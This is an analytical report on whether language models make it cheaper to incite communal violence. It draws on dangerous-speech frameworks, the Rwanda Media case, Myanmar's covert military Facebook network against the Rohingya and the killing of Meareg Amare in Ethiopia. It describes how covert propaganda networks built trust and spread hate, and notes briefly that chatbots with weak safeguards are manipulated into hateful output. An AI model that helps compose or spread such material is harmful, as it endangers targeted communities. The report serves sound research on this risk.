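# Language models and the cost of inciting communal violence

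## Incitement, dangerous speech and the steps from a message to an attack

Communal violence is violence against people for belonging to an ethnic, religious or similar community. Before it starts, politicians, clerics, broadcasters or neighbors usually portray the other community as a menace, and some of them urge an attack. Generative models, AI systems that produce text, images, audio or video on request, can now do much of the work of composing such material. This raises the question of whether they reduce the money or effort needed to incite communal violence and, if so, whether more attacks would follow.

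The Institute for Strategic Dialogue's *Radicalisation in Closed Loops* (2026) notes that conversational models are part of everyday digital life. Researchers told ABC News in August 2025 that hateful content online was rising because some chatbots have weak safeguards and users can easily manipulate them. Hateful synthetic media (material that a generative model has made or altered) already reaches large audiences. GNET, a research network on extremism and technology, describes a video posted on X in February 2024 that set an AI-generated English version of a 1935 Hitler speech over real wartime footage. It drew nearly eight million views and was still online in October 2025. The model supplied an English voice for ideas that were almost ninety years old, and nothing in the case indicates that a viewer went on to hurt anyone.

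### Hate speech, incitement and dehumanization

Hate speech attacks or demeans people for belonging to a group, whether or not it calls for violence. Incitement urges others to commit violence or discrimination. Dehumanization portrays members of a group as less than human, for example as vermin or disease.

An invented case shows how hate speech, incitement, dehumanizing language and false rumors differ. A hill village and a valley village share a market. A trader who tells customters that valley people are all thieves is engaging in hate speech but not urging any action. If the trader tells customers to drive valley people out of the market, that is incitement. A preacher who calls valley people an infestation is dehumanizing them. He gives no instruction, but his listeners know that infestations are exterminated. A mother who passes on a false report that valley men are arming for a raid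 tonight may hate nobody and want only to keep her children safe, but her message could still get people killed. The United States Holocaust Memorial Museum's *Defusing Hate* (2016) notes that such rumors can make violence look like justified self-defense even when nobody intended violence.

### Benesch's framework

The mother's rumor counts as "dangerous speech", though it fits neither "hate speech" nor "incitement" well. Susan Benesch writes in *Dangerous speech* that she proposed this category in the early 2010s. It covers any expression, in words or images, that can raise the risk that its audience will attack people from another group or condone such attacks. The practical guide of the Dangerous Speech Project, which Benesch founded, explains that the definition refers to risk because people attack others for many reasons, and often the attackers themselves cannot name them all. According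 to the guide, the definition includes condoning because even in mass violence only a small proportion of people, usually young men, carry out the attacks, while a much larger number approve.

To judge a message, an analyst works through five elements:

- The speaker may have authority over the listeners, as an official or a preacher does, or may simply be a trusted friend.
- The audience may be frightened, poor, or already surrounded by alarming stories.
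- The message may contain a familiar justification for violence, such as dehumanization or the claim that the other group is about to attack.
- The social and historical context may include earlier killings, competition for land or water, or laws that mark one group as inferior.
- The medium may be the audience's only source of news, or one that it particularly trusts.

Speech is dangerous only if it has an inflammatory message and a susceptible audience. Nothing else is always necessary, so even an anonymous leaflet can be dangerous. A message can be anywhere from harmless to very dangerous.

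A short film from Pakistan shows how much a message's effect can depend on its framing, the country where it spreads and the fears of its audience. A charity staged a mock kidnapping to raise awareness of child abduction, and at the end of the film the child comes back safely. In mid-2017 a version without the ending or the charity's name began to circulate on WhatsApp in India, with a false claim that people were kidnapping children there. Frightened people forwarded it, and lynchings followed. As this and many similar rumors spread, mobs in India killed 33 people between January 2017 and July 2018.

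The choice of language can have a similar effect. After Kenya's post-election violence of 2007–2008, more than one Kenyan told Benesch that they heard a message in English or Kiswahili with their heads, and the same message in their mother tongue with their hearts. These are a few anecdotal remarks from fieldwork, but they are relevant to language models because the models can translate. They also help explain why no list of forbidden words can identify dangerous speech, a point Benesch made to Angwin (2023) in *The Alarming Rise of Dangerous Speech*.

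The United States Holocaust Memorial Museum's *Countering Dangerous Speech, Protecting Free Speech*, a report on a 2014 seminar, describes dangerous speech as narrower than hate speech, most of which leads to no violence, and broader than incitement, because it includes speech that prepares an audience for violence without urging anything. Some dangerous speech is not hate speech, however, since a rumor spread out of fear need not express hatred.

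Benesch developed the framework by looking for common features in leaders' rhetoric from the months and years before major violence. This is a weakness, because the method cannot show how often the same rhetoric appears in places that stay peaceful. The museum's report describes hateful speech as common and mass violence as rare, so an analyst who went by the message alone would raise many false alarms. The Dangerous Speech Project itself calls a finding of dangerousness an educated guess that requires close knowledge of the local language and conditions.

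### The legal thresholds

Article III(c) of the Genocide Convention of 1948, the treaty at issue in the International Court of Justice's 2026 judgment on Myanmar, makes "direct and public incitement to commit genocide" punishable. Genocide requires an intent to destroy a national, ethnic, racial or religious group in whole or in part, so the article does not cover incitement to an ordinary communal riot.

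Article 20 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights reaches much further. It obliges states to outlaw the advocacy of national, racial or religious hatred where this amounts to incitement to discrimination, hostility or violence. States have put that duty into law in very different ways, and some have not done so at all. The UN human rights office, OHCHR, therefore held a series of expert workshops, which ended in October 2012 with the Rabat Plan of Action. OHCHR's *Informe de la Alta Comisionada de las Naciones Unidas* (2013) contains the text. The experts separated speech that is a crime from speech that may justify only a civil suit or an administrative sanction, and both from speech that is lawful but still troubling. For the criminal category they proposed a test in six parts:

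- Context: the social and political conditions in which someone made and spread the statement.
- Speaker: the standing of the person or organization with that particular audience.
- Intent: negligence and recklessness are not enough, and neither is merely circulating the material.
- Content and form: how provocative and direct the statement was, its style, and the kind of argument in it.
- Extent: how public the statement was, how often and by what means it went out, how many people it reached, and whether they had the means to act on it.
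- Likelihood, including imminence: a reasonable probability that the speech would succeed in inciting action against the group.

A statement must meet all six criteria to amount to a crime, according to the one-page summary from Faith4Rights (2022) and the United Nations guidance on hate speech for its field staff. The experts deliberately set a high threshold because they regarded limits on speech as an exception that states must justify.

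Most of Benesch's elements reappear in the Rabat test, which mainly adds intent. The mother with the false rumor did not intend to incite anyone, so her message could be the most dangerous one in the market and still not be a crime. The intent requirement also suggests how the test would apply to machine-written text. Someone who publishes a model's draft to get a crowd to attack its neighbors has the same intent as someone who wrote every word. An automated account that stirs up hatred when nobody intended it to would be a harder case.

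The experts saw a pervasive pattern in which real incitement goes unprosecuted while governments use vague incitement laws to persecute minorities.

### The Media case

The International Criminal Tribunal for Rwanda (ICTR) had to decide what "direct" incitement means in practice. The UN Security Council created the tribunal after the 1994 genocide, which killed about 800,000 Tutsi and moderate Hutu in under 100 days. Three men stood trial in the Media case. Ferdinand Nahimana, a historian, and Jean-Bosco Barayagwiza, a lawyer, had helped found the radio station RTLM, and Hassan Ngeze edited the newspaper *Kangura*. In 2003 the trial judges convicted all three of genocide, incitement to genocide and other crimes. The appeal judgment, ICTR's *Nahimana et al. v. The Prosecutor* (2007), overturned several of those convictions and defined direct incitement more exactly.

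The appeal judges held that direct incitement requires a call to commit genocide, not just a vague or indirect suggestion. Hate speech without such a call is not direct incitement, even though it often precedes or accompanies it. In support, the judges noted that delegates drafting the Genocide Convention twice rejected Soviet proposals to cover hate propaganda as well.

The defense wanted to narrow the crime further, to explicit, unequivocal calls, but the ICTR judges refused. A court must judge words by their meaning in their specific context, including the nuances of Kinyarwanda, even if an outsider might find them ambiguous. It cannot convict if the words remain ambiguous in that context.

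The judges then examined individual broadcasts from the first months of 1994. On 1 January an RTLM presenter had warned Hutu listeners of a Tutsi threat. The judges agreed that this encouraged ethnic hatred, and thought it perhaps implied that Hutu should act, but they could not find beyond reasonable doubt that it called for genocide. On 14 March the station had named a man as a member of the RPF, the Tutsi-led rebel movement, along with members of his family. This was perhaps an implicit call to kill his children, but again the judges could not be sure. They found no direct incitement in any of the broadcasts they examined from before 6 April, the day the president's death set off the mass killing, but they did find it in some broadcasts after that date. The setting had changed by then, and so had the words, since the trial judges had found that the station's output became more virulent.

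Incitement to genocide is an inchoate offense, meaning the crime is complete once the speaker utters or publishes the words, even if no genocide follows. Prosecutors therefore did not have to show that any broadcast led to a killing. In 1948 the committee drafting the Genocide Convention rejected a United States proposal to remove incitement from the list of punishable acts, by 27 votes to 16 with five abstentions. Many of the delegates in the majority explained that a convention meant to prevent genocide had to reach incitement before anyone acted on it. In practice, international prosecutors have brought the charge only after mass violence.

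Unlike incitement, instigating genocide requires that the words contributed substantially to the crime. The appeal judges found this proved for RTLM's broadcasts after 6 April but not for the earlier ones. They reversed Nahimana's genocide conviction because no evidence showed that he had played an active part in the later broadcasts. They upheld his incitement conviction because he had authority over the station's staff and had failed to prevent or punish what they aired. The judges reduced the sentences to 30 years for Nahimana, 32 for Barayagwiza and 35 for Ngeze, according to Scoop.

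A conviction for incitement is therefore weak evidence that the speech led to violence. The verdict does not establish how much RTLM added to the killing, which has to be measured separately.

### Five steps, and where a language model could matter

The work of turning a message into an attack can be divided into five steps: writing the message, fitting it to an audience, getting it seen, gathering people to act, and avoiding punishment. Real events are less orderly, and a panicked crowd may skip several steps. The division is useful because each step takes different work, and a model that removes the work of one step may leave the others just as hard.

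A language model is a program trained on a very large body of text to predict what comes next. Given some opening words, it calculates which continuations are likely, adds one, and repeats until it has a passage. Developers then train it further to follow instructions and decline some requests. The trained model can draft, rewrite and translate text in seconds. Many models run on their developer's servers, where the company can monitor use and block users. Anyone can download the parameters of an open-weight model and run it outside the developer's control.

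A language model helps most plainly with writing, but a fluent speaker with a grievance could always write a hostile message easily. The kidnapping rumor in India needed an edited video and a false claim. Fitting a message to an audience is harder because the writer must know the dialect, the old quarrels and the names that people trust. A model could help an outsider do this, or help someone who wants many versions at once, but a local agitator may need no help. How well a model does this depends on the language, since there is little digital text to learn from in a low-resource language such as Tigrinya.

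How many people see a message depends heavily on who passes it on. In November 2017 Jayda Fransen, deputy leader of the British far-right group Britain First, had 52,776 followers on Twitter. Donald Trump, who then had more than 42 million, retweeted violent videos that Fransen had shared, one of them under a false title that blamed a Muslim migrant. A language model can write posts for a covert network, a set of seemingly independent accounts that one actor secretly runs, but it cannot give those accounts a following like Trump's.

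Gathering people to act is even further from what a text generator produces. The Media case includes evidence of Ngeze at roadblocks in the Rwandan town of Gisenyi, telling the men there to stop every vehicle, check identity cards and set Tutsi aside. Others then killed those set aside. This required men who were present, organized and willing. A model might help inciters avoid punishment by making authorship harder to trace, but the Rabat experts' complaint about unprosecuted incitement suggests that many already face little risk of prosecution.

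### Cheaper incitement and more violence

Uplift is what a model adds to an actor's existing ability, and it should be assessed at each step. Even large uplift in writing need not produce more attacks. If drafting took no effort and the number of hostile messages rose tenfold, violence would increase only if susceptible people saw the additional messages, the messages moved some who would otherwise have stayed at home, and circumstances then allowed those people to act. If any one of these conditions mostly failed, the additional messages would make little difference.

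There are reasons to think that the steps from a message to an attack often fail. George Washington University's *Countering hate speech* (2021) cites research on persuasion in which the same hateful message affects people differently, often depending on what they were already disposed to believe. Even when hatred does grow, moral, cultural, political and legal inhibitions can keep people from acting on it. The history of RTLM is consistent with this, though it is only one case. RTLM was a company with shareholders, a steering committee and a staff of journalists, and a shortage of text does not seem to have held its founders back.

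The opposing argument is that the volume of messages matters. According to the Dangerous Speech Project, repetition tends to make an idea more acceptable, and social barriers to violence weaken as dangerous speech saturates a community. If so, a large number of messages could change what people will tolerate even if no single message would have influenced anyone. Cheap messages sent everywhere would also be more likely to reach the few places where tensions are already high and one rumor is enough to start violence. Both effects seem plausible, but they depend on how audiences behave, so a test of how fluently a model writes cannot confirm either.

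## Myanmar: how the military used Facebook against the Rohingya

Long before language models existed, Myanmar's military could produce hostile messages in bulk by ordering its personnel to write them. It ran a covert network on Facebook for years before its attacks on the Rohingya in 2016 and 2017, and kept running it during them. The operation gives a rough idea of how much labor such propaganda required before language models. It is harder to establish how much the propaganda added to the violence, because the military that spread it also carried out the attacks.

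### Facebook's arrival and the anti-Muslim campaigns

The Rohingya are a mostly Muslim minority from Rakhine State in western Myanmar, a largely Buddhist country. Many Rohingya families have lived there for generations, but successive governments have treated them as illegal immigrants, and a 1982 citizenship law left most of them stateless.

Under military rule, few people could get online, and a SIM card could cost hundreds of dollars. Political liberalization began in 2010, and the price fell to about $1.50 after foreign phone companies entered the market in 2014. According to K4DM (2025), a Canadian-backed research program on Myanmar, about half the population had access to a mobile phone by 2016, and 18 million people used Facebook by 2018. For most of them, Facebook was effectively the internet. In Benesch's terms, the medium had few rivals, and the audience had little practice judging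 what it read there.

Myanmar had serious communal violence before Facebook was widely used there. In 2012, when only a small fraction of the population had a mobile phone, Buddhists and Muslims fought in Rakhine after the rape and murder of a Buddhist woman. Nearly 200 people died and about 140,000 fled their homes, most of them Rohingya. Over the next few years, nationalist monks, including Ashin Wirathu, toured the country urging Buddhists to boycott Muslim shops. Their sermons circulated on DVDs, in pamphlets, and increasingly on Facebook. Ma Ba Tha, a large organization of monks and lay supporters, campaigned for laws restricting interfaith marriage and religious conversion, which parliament passed in 2015.

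The clearest early case of a Facebook post preceding a riot comes from Mandalay, Myanmar's second city. In July 2014 Wirathu shared an accusation that the Muslim owners of a tea shop had raped a Buddhist employee, and the post identified the shop. A crowd gathered there, and two men, one Buddhist and one Muslim, died in the rioting that followed. The accusation was later found to be invented. The authorities blocked Facebook in the city and also imposed a curfew, so the calm that followed cannot be credited to the block alone. The post required very little work, because Wirathu had a large following and angry readers knew from the post where to go.

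### The clearance operations of 2016 and 2017

In October 2016 a new Rohingya armed group, later known as the Arakan Rohingya Salvation Army (ARSA), attacked border police posts and killed nine officers. The army responded with what it called clearance operations. Soldiers burned villages, and tens of thousands of Rohingya fled to Bangladesh. On 25 August 2017 ARSA attacked about 30 police posts and an army base, and the army began a second, much larger operation.

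The International Court of Justice accepted that at least 10,000 people died, more than 700,000 fled to Bangladesh in 2017, and about 392 villages were partly or wholly destroyed, according to *The Rohingya genocide ruling, explained*, a guide to the judgment. The court's findings include indiscriminate shooting, the burning of people inside their houses, sexual violence and the killing of infants, as deHahn (2026) reports in *International Court of Justice's judgment on Myanmar's genocide of Rohingya people*. Non-Rohingya areas in the same places remained untouched.

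Soldiers and police led the attacks, but some civilians joined them. Their involvement is important to the question of incitement because civilians, unlike soldiers, do not usually act under orders.

### Inside the military's network

In October 2018, *The New York Times* described the military's Facebook operation, citing people with inside knowledge of it. They said as many as 700 people worked on it, in shifts, at bases near the capital, Naypyidaw. To keep the work secret, all but the most senior had to hand in their phones at the door. The operation had begun about five years earlier. *Hate speech in Myanmar (since early 2010s)*, a case entry from the NATO-accredited cyber defense center CCDCOE, also dates the campaign to the early 2010s and says its exact start is unknown.

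The staff first set up pages with no visible connection to the military. Some looked like news outlets, and others were fan pages for pop stars, models and a beauty queen. The staff built large followings for these pages before using them to distribute false news, lurid photographs and inflammatory posts, often about Muslims. Some of the photographs showed corpses falsely described as victims of Rohingya massacres. The staff timed posts for the hours when most people were online. Other personnel used troll accounts to spread the posts further, shout down critics and provoke quarrels in the comments. Some staff also gathered intelligence on popular accounts and on critics of the military.

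In September 2017, two weeks into the second clearance operation, two chain messages spread on Facebook Messenger. One warned Buddhists that Muslims were about to attack on the anniversary of 11 September 2001, and the other warned Muslims that nationalist monks were organizing protests against them. The *Times* attributed both to military intelligence. Researchers who had followed the campaign told the paper that its purpose was to make people feel vulnerable, so that they would look to the military for protection. Myanmar civil society groups had reported the messages to Facebook, and later wrote that the messages had spread across the country and led to at least three violent incidents. That number is small given how widely the messages spread, which fits the researchers' view that the aim was fear more than riots.

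The Independent Investigative Mechanism for Myanmar (IIMM), which the UN Human Rights Council set up in 2018 to collect evidence for prosecutions, published better documentation in 2024. Its *Anti-Rohingya Hate Speech on Facebook* analyzes both the content of pages and the connections between them. According to Prothom Alo's *Myanmar army behind Facebook pages spewing hate speech*, the investigators examined activity on 43 pages in the second half of 2017 and found 10,485 items of hate speech. Most of the pages had no outward link to the military, and some covered celebrity news and popular culture.

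Dawn, a Pakistani newspaper, describes how investigators linked the pages. The pages often shared creators, administrators and editors, and they regularly posted from internet addresses that the military also used. Identical material often appeared on several pages, sometimes within minutes. The identical posts could have an innocent explanation, since fan pages do copy each other, but an innocent fan page has no reason to post from a military address. The investigators also compared dates and found that the campaign ran while soldiers were burning villages and continued as the survivors fled.

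The military also spread its message openly. In early September 2017 its commander, Senior General Min Aung Hlaing, used his own Facebook page to describe the "Bengali problem", his term for the Rohingya's presence, as a job that earlier governments had failed to finish. UN News' *Myanmar’s Rohingya people called ‘Muslim dogs’ before attacks, ICJ hears* (2026) reports that Jessica Jones, a lawyer for The Gambia, told the court about an August 2017 Facebook video in which a soldier openly encouraged violence against the Rohingya.

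### How much labor the posts took

The IIMM's total of 10,485 items over six months averages about 57 a day across the whole network, or between one and two a day per page. If all 700 people in the *Times* account had worked only on these pages, each would have produced an average of about 15 hateful items in those six months.

This comparison is crude because the staff figure is an upper estimate from anonymous sources, the 43 pages may have been only part of the network, and the count leaves out comments, private messages and harmless celebrity news. It still suggests that composing hateful posts was a small part of the work. A handful of people could have written 57 short posts a day, particularly when many were copies. Staff presumably spent the rest of their time keeping fans entertained, running troll accounts, arguing in comment threads and watching opponents.

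### The UN mission and the "determining role"

Many accounts of Myanmar cite the United Nations as saying that Facebook played a "determining role" in the violence. The phrase comes from a press briefing in Geneva on 12 March 2018, where Marzuki Darusman, chair of the UN Independent International Fact-Finding Mission on Myanmar, said that social media had played such a role and that in Myanmar social media meant Facebook. The mission was separate from the Independent Investigative Mechanism for Myanmar (IIMM). The Human Rights Council had created the mission in 2017 to establish the facts of the abuses, and it had not finished its work when Darusman spoke.

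The mission was more careful in its report, published that August. It called the role of social media significant and Facebook "a useful instrument" for people who wanted to spread hate. It judged the company's response slow and ineffective, and regretted that Facebook could not supply figures on hate speech in Myanmar. It did not reach a conclusion on the extent to which Facebook posts had led to discrimination and violence, which it said still needed an independent and thorough examination.

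The report supports a weaker claim than Darusman's remark, because an instrument can be useful to people who would have acted anyway. It is also the better source, since three commissioners and their staff had weighed the evidence for it. The longer version documents more than 150 public accounts, pages and groups that regularly spread hate speech against Muslims or the Rohingya. They belonged to officials, monks, nationalist groups and self-described news outlets as well as to the military, so the covert network was one of many sources of hate speech.

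### Facebook's response

Facebook was poorly equipped to detect the military's campaign. Reuters reported in August 2018 that only two Burmese speakers were reviewing reported posts for the company in early 2015. Facebook's automatic translation was so poor that it turned a post calling for the killing of Muslims into a remark about rainbows. Many people in Myanmar also typed in a local font encoding that differed from the international standard, which made automatic detection harder.

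On 28 August 2018, within about a day of the mission's report, Facebook removed 18 accounts and 52 pages and banned 20 people and organizations, including Min Aung Hlaing. Almost 12 million people had followed the accounts and pages. According to DFRLab's *Inauthentic anti-Rohingya Facebook assets in Myanmar removed* (2020), critics said Facebook had acted too late to prevent the incitement. The worst of the violence had ended months earlier. In October 2018, Facebook removed another 13 pages and 10 accounts that looked like independent entertainment, beauty and information pages but were connected to the military. About 1.35 million people followed at least one of those pages.

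Facebook had also commissioned a human rights assessment from BSR (Business for Social Responsibility), a nonprofit consultancy, and published it in November 2018. BSR concluded that before 2018 Facebook had not done enough to stop people from using the platform to create division and incite violence offline, and Facebook said it agreed. BSR recommended that the company enforce its policies more strictly, add staff who knew the country, preserve evidence of abuses and prepare early for the 2020 election. It also noted that the relationship between posts and offline harm was not fully understood. Facebook paid for the review, which is a reason for caution, though the main finding was critical of the company.

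Covert campaigning continued after the removals. In 2020 Facebook took down at least three pages that it attributed to members of the Myanmar police. DFRLab describes the pages as hostile to the Rohingya and favorable to the police. One presented itself as a source of true news about Myanmar. Some human rights activists objected that Facebook had banned armed groups such as ARSA while still letting the military operate on the platform. K4DM recounts that after the 2021 coup, the military's supporters used the same methods against the pro-democracy movement.

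When the IIMM's analysis appeared in 2024, a Facebook spokesperson said the 43 pages were gone and the company was cooperating with international investigators, according to Rohingya Vision. Enforcement has remained inconsistent. Human Rights Myanmar, an advocacy group, more recently monitored over 600 hateful posts on Facebook, Telegram and TikTok. Facebook deleted half of those on its platform during the monitoring, but most of the rest stayed up even after the group reported them and appealed.

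### The judgment of November 2026

The Gambia sued Myanmar under the Genocide Convention in 2019, on behalf of the 57 members of the Organisation of Islamic Cooperation. The case went to the International Court of Justice (ICJ), which hears disputes between states and cannot try individuals. On 19 November 2026 the court ruled by nine votes to six that Myanmar had committed genocide against the Rohingya of northern Rakhine, the first time it had held a state responsible for committing genocide.

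The Global Centre for the Responsibility to Protect's *The Concluding Stage of The Gambia v Myanmar Genocide Case* describes how The Gambia used the IIMM's analysis to argue that the military had deliberately produced and spread hate speech, chiefly on Facebook. The ICJ's judgment, *The Gambia v. Myanmar* (2026), examines hate speech in paragraphs 153 to 168, as part of its review of the factual evidence. It deals first with Min Aung Hlaing and the armed forces and then, from paragraph 161, with what it calls the "Facebook military network".

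The judges returned to the subject in paragraphs 402 to 404, this time treating it as evidence of intent. Intent is usually the hardest part of a genocide case to prove, because a state rarely announces that it means to destroy a group. The court has to infer it from conduct, and may do so only if no other inference is reasonable. The judges held that Myanmar's actions had "portrayed the Rohingya both as subhuman and as a violent threat" (quoted in deHahn) and had contributed to a climate in which their destruction became more likely. Hate speech was one of ten factors. The others included discriminatory laws, earlier military operations, the selective burning of Rohingya villages, sexual violence and the targeting of children, so the finding of genocide did not depend on the Facebook pages.

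Six judges dissented on genocide. They accepted that Myanmar's forces had committed serious human rights violations but thought that forced displacement or collective punishment could reasonably explain the same facts. Marko Milanovic, a professor of international law, writes in *Gambia v. Myanmar* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026) that the majority kept the strict test of earlier cases but handled the evidence more flexibly, relying mainly on UN investigators where earlier judgments had relied on a criminal tribunal. The IIMM reports on its *ICJ* page that the judges gave considerable weight to six of its analytical reports. It had shared nine with the parties, including the Facebook study.

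The judges considered incitement separately, in paragraphs 489 to 506. By 14 votes to one, they found that Myanmar had not directly and publicly incited private persons to commit genocide. Of the nine judges who found genocide, only Judge Hmoud dissented on incitement. The other eight included Navi Pillay, who had presided over the trial of RTLM's founders at the Rwanda tribunal.

The two findings are compatible because they concern different legal questions. Evidence of intent can include anything that shows what a state wanted, such as years of dehumanizing posts. Direct incitement requires an actual call to commit genocide, as in the Media case, and much of what investigators and reporters describe on the military's pages contains no such call. False massacre photographs and warnings of an imminent attack can prepare an audience for violence without including a call to commit it.

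The charge was also limited to private persons, so the finding does not cover what officers told their own troops. The court did hold, by nine votes to six, that Myanmar had broken its duty to prevent genocide, because it did nothing to restrain the civilians who took part.

### What the propaganda added

One argument against Facebook having had a large effect is that the army had carried out mass expulsions without it. The army drove about 200,000 Rohingya into Bangladesh in 1978 and about 250,000 in 1991 and 1992, when Myanmar had no public internet. By 2017 it had decades of experience in burning villages, and it had the troops, vehicles and command structure to do so on a greater scale without Facebook. The communal violence of 2012 shows that civilians could also attack each other in large numbers when hardly anyone was online.

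K4DM takes the opposite view, that hate speech on Facebook fuelled campaigns against the Rohingya that led to genocide. The usual evidence for this is timing, which is hard to interpret. The researcher Raymond Serrato analyzed 15,000 posts from a Facebook group with 55,000 Ma Ba Tha supporters. Interactions rose by 200% on 24 and 25 August 2017, around the ARSA attacks. The posts may have made readers more willing to support what the army did next, but the surge looks at least partly like a reaction to the attacks.

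Comments are slightly better evidence that an audience was listening. One post in the network attracted more than 200 comments calling for Rohingya to be shot, killed or expelled, according to Rohingya Vision. But the military's own troll accounts also wrote comments, and a person who types a threat in Yangon may never go near Rakhine.

The propaganda may have persuaded some Rakhine villagers to join the attacks, made soldiers readier to obey, or made the wider public more willing to accept the violence. The last seems the most plausible, because the network's celebrity pages reached a national audience, most of whom lived too far from the killing to take part. When Aung San Suu Kyi, then the country's civilian leader, went to The Hague in December 2019 to defend Myanmar against the charge of genocide, crowds at home rallied in support. But prejudice against the Rohingya was widespread before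 Facebook, and the page counts and rallies do not show how many minds the campaign changed.

On this evidence, the army would very probably have carried out the clearance operations without its Facebook network. The network may well have made the operations less politically damaging to the army at home, and it may have drawn in some of the civilians who took part. The size of either effect is unknown.

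### Which steps were expensive

Writing the posts cost little because the staff needed only a few dozen hateful items a day and copied many of them from page to page. Tailoring the posts to their audience also cost little, because the writers were Burmese and knew the fears, the slang and the celebrities. A capable model might have saved the most money for a foreign government, which would have had to recruit such people.

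To get its posts seen, the military spent years building followings for Facebook pages about pop stars and beauty queens. It could not have gained those followers' trust quickly. Much of the work was writing, such as gossip, captions and replies to fans. A language model could have done some of it, but the military would still have had to attract followers.

Gathering people to act was the most expensive step because it took an army, but Myanmar was already paying for one. A militia, or a party without troops, would have had to pay the full cost itself.

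For years, the military avoided punishment with very little effort. It ran the pages under false identities and with some secrecy, and few people at Facebook could read them. The eventual penalties were the loss of the pages in 2018 and, eight years later, a court judgment against the state. The court also found, by 11 votes to four, that Myanmar had failed to punish the people responsible.

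## Ethiopia: ethnic incitement where moderation was thin

Myanmar's military had to house and supervise the people who wrote its propaganda. In Ethiopia, politicians, activists and ordinary users did much of the same work unpaid, on several sides of several conflicts. Facebook had few staff who could read what they wrote. The best-known case is the killing of a chemistry professor in November 2021, about three weeks after accusations against him appeared on Facebook. His son is suing Meta, Facebook's parent company, in Kenya.

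### From the 2019 protests to the Tigray war

Ethiopia is a federation whose regions largely follow ethnic lines. The Tigray People's Liberation Front (TPLF), the party of a small northern minority, dominated the governing coalition from 1991 until mass protests in Oromia and Amhara, the two most populous regions, brought Abiy Ahmed to power in 2018. Facebook had a much smaller audience in Ethiopia than in Myanmar. Amnesty International's *A Death Sentence for My Father* (2023) puts it at 6.4 million users in 2021, about 5% of the population. But those users included many politicians, journalists and activists, and decades of repression had left people with few other sources of news.

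In October 2019 Jawar Mohammed, an Oromo opposition figure, posted that the government wanted to withdraw his police guards and that his life was in danger. Anyone could have written the post, but Jawar had a vast following. About 1,000 supporters gathered at his house, and protests spread across Oromia. In two days, security forces and intercommunal attacks killed 86 people. Jawar then posted an appeal to clear the roads and reconcile, and the violence stopped shortly afterwards.

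In June 2020 gunmen killed Hachalu Hundessa, a singer and activist popular among the Oromo. Within hours Facebook users were calling for revenge, particularly against the Amhara, whom some referred to in code as "settlers". Mob violence and a police crackdown killed at least 177 people. The government shut down the internet on 30 June and kept it off for three weeks. The Ethiopian Human Rights Commission dated the attacks it investigated to between 29 June and 2 July. Much of the killing therefore happened after the shutdown began, so Facebook posts may have helped to start the attacks but cannot have sustained them.

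The Tigray war began on 4 November 2020, when federal troops and forces from the Amhara region fought the TPLF. Amnesty found that all parties had committed war crimes and cites an estimate of up to 600,000 civilian deaths. A day after the fighting started, the government cut off internet and telephone service in Tigray, so most people there could neither see nor answer what others were posting about them. A peace agreement ended the war in November 2022, but *Meta Returns to Kenya’s High Court Over Hate Speech in Ethiopia* (Gathimba, 2026) says the truce has since collapsed.

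### Many speakers, and named targets

During the war, the speakers ranged from the prime minister to anonymous commenters. In July 2021 Abiy posted a message calling Tigrayan forces "weeds" and a "cancer". Users shared it more than 8,000 times, and it was still online in October 2023. The post was ostensibly about an armed enemy, but a UN-appointed commission of experts found that social media posts commonly implied that all Tigrayans supported the enemy. Similarly, the word "junta", first used for the TPLF's fighters, came to include Tigrayans in general.

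Ethiopians abroad played an unusually large part in this. Amnesty credits the diaspora with leading the Oromo protests, mainly through Facebook, and Jawar campaigned from the United States until 2018. Such activists did not need a translator, and those who stayed abroad faced little risk from any violence that followed.

The Ethiopian state also had a covert network, so the contrast with Myanmar is only partial. In 2021 Facebook removed a set of fake accounts that it linked to people associated with the government's Information Network Security Agency. Amnesty's report concentrates on speech against Tigrayans, so it does not give a full picture of what each side posted.

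Some posts singled out individuals. Lucy Kassa, an Ethiopian journalist, fled to Nairobi after Facebook users incited violence against her over her reporting from Tigray. While she was there, a government account with hundreds of thousands of followers published her photograph and called for her arrest, and she had to move again. Other users falsely accused Fisseha Tekle, an Amnesty researcher who had documented abuses in the war, of being a TPLF agent. He lives in Kenya and says he cannot safely go home.

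### The killing of Meareg Amare

Meareg Amare, a Tigrayan, was a chemistry professor at Bahir Dar University, in the capital of the Amhara region. In October 2021 Facebook posts gave his name, photograph, workplace and home address. They called him a TPLF supporter and accused him of stealing large sums, which his family denied, according to Amnesty International. Commenters called him a snake and a threat to the Amhara. Gathimba writes that some commenters complained that the posts would only warn him, and urged others to act quickly.

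His son, Abrham Meareg, repeatedly reported the posts to Facebook. On 3 November a group of men followed the professor home from the university and shot him outside his house. According to the lawsuit, he lay dying for seven hours while the men threatened to shoot anyone who helped him. Abrham told the court that the family later fled to the United States (*Meareg & 2 others v Meta Platforms, INC*, Kenya Law, 2025).

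The BBC reported in December 2022, citing the petitioners' legal papers, that Facebook had removed one post after the killing, and that another, which the company had promised to take down, was still online on 8 December, more than a year later.

The posts, the personal details in them and the killing are well documented. The evidence that Abrham complained to Facebook is mainly his own statements, though Meta could check them against its records. Three claims remain allegations: that the gunmen acted because of the posts, that Facebook's ranking system helped the posts reach them, and that faster removal would have saved Meareg's life.

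The timing and the comments urging haste support Abrham's claim. But Tigrayans in Bahir Dar were in danger even without Facebook. In December 2020, men at a bus station there stopped a Tigrayan woman, Abrehet Kahsay, identified her by the name on her identity card and had her detained. The federal government declared a state of emergency the day before Meareg's death, as Tigrayan forces advanced. His neighbors and colleagues also presumably knew where he lived. Even so, the posts gave his address to strangers and showed them that other people wanted him dead, which probably added to the danger. To conclude more than that, a court would need to know who the gunmen were and what they had read.

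### Languages, staff and detection

Ethiopians speak 85 languages, and by Amnesty's count Meta could moderate only four. The four that Meta names (Amharic, Oromo, Somali and Tigrinya) are the first languages of about three quarters of the population. One of the organizations that joined the lawsuit told the court that Facebook's review center in Nairobi failed to take down the posts Abrham had reported even though it handled Amharic, so the lack of moderation in other languages does not explain that failure.

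Staffing was a more serious weakness, and the best evidence for it comes from internal documents that Frances Haugen, a former Facebook product manager, disclosed to the United States Congress in 2021. In one document from that year, staff put Ethiopia at "dire" risk of violence and scored the company's capacity to deal with violent and inciting content there at zero out of three. In another, an employee acknowledged a lack of "human review capacity" before Ethiopia's 2021 election. Employees wrote these assessments for colleagues and had little reason to exaggerate the company's failings.

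Facebook also let local organizations, its "trusted partners", report dangerous posts through a special channel. A member of one told Amnesty that the company was extremely slow to react and did not understand which words could set off violence locally. Another partner recalled Facebook staff answering that they were not "arbiters of truth".

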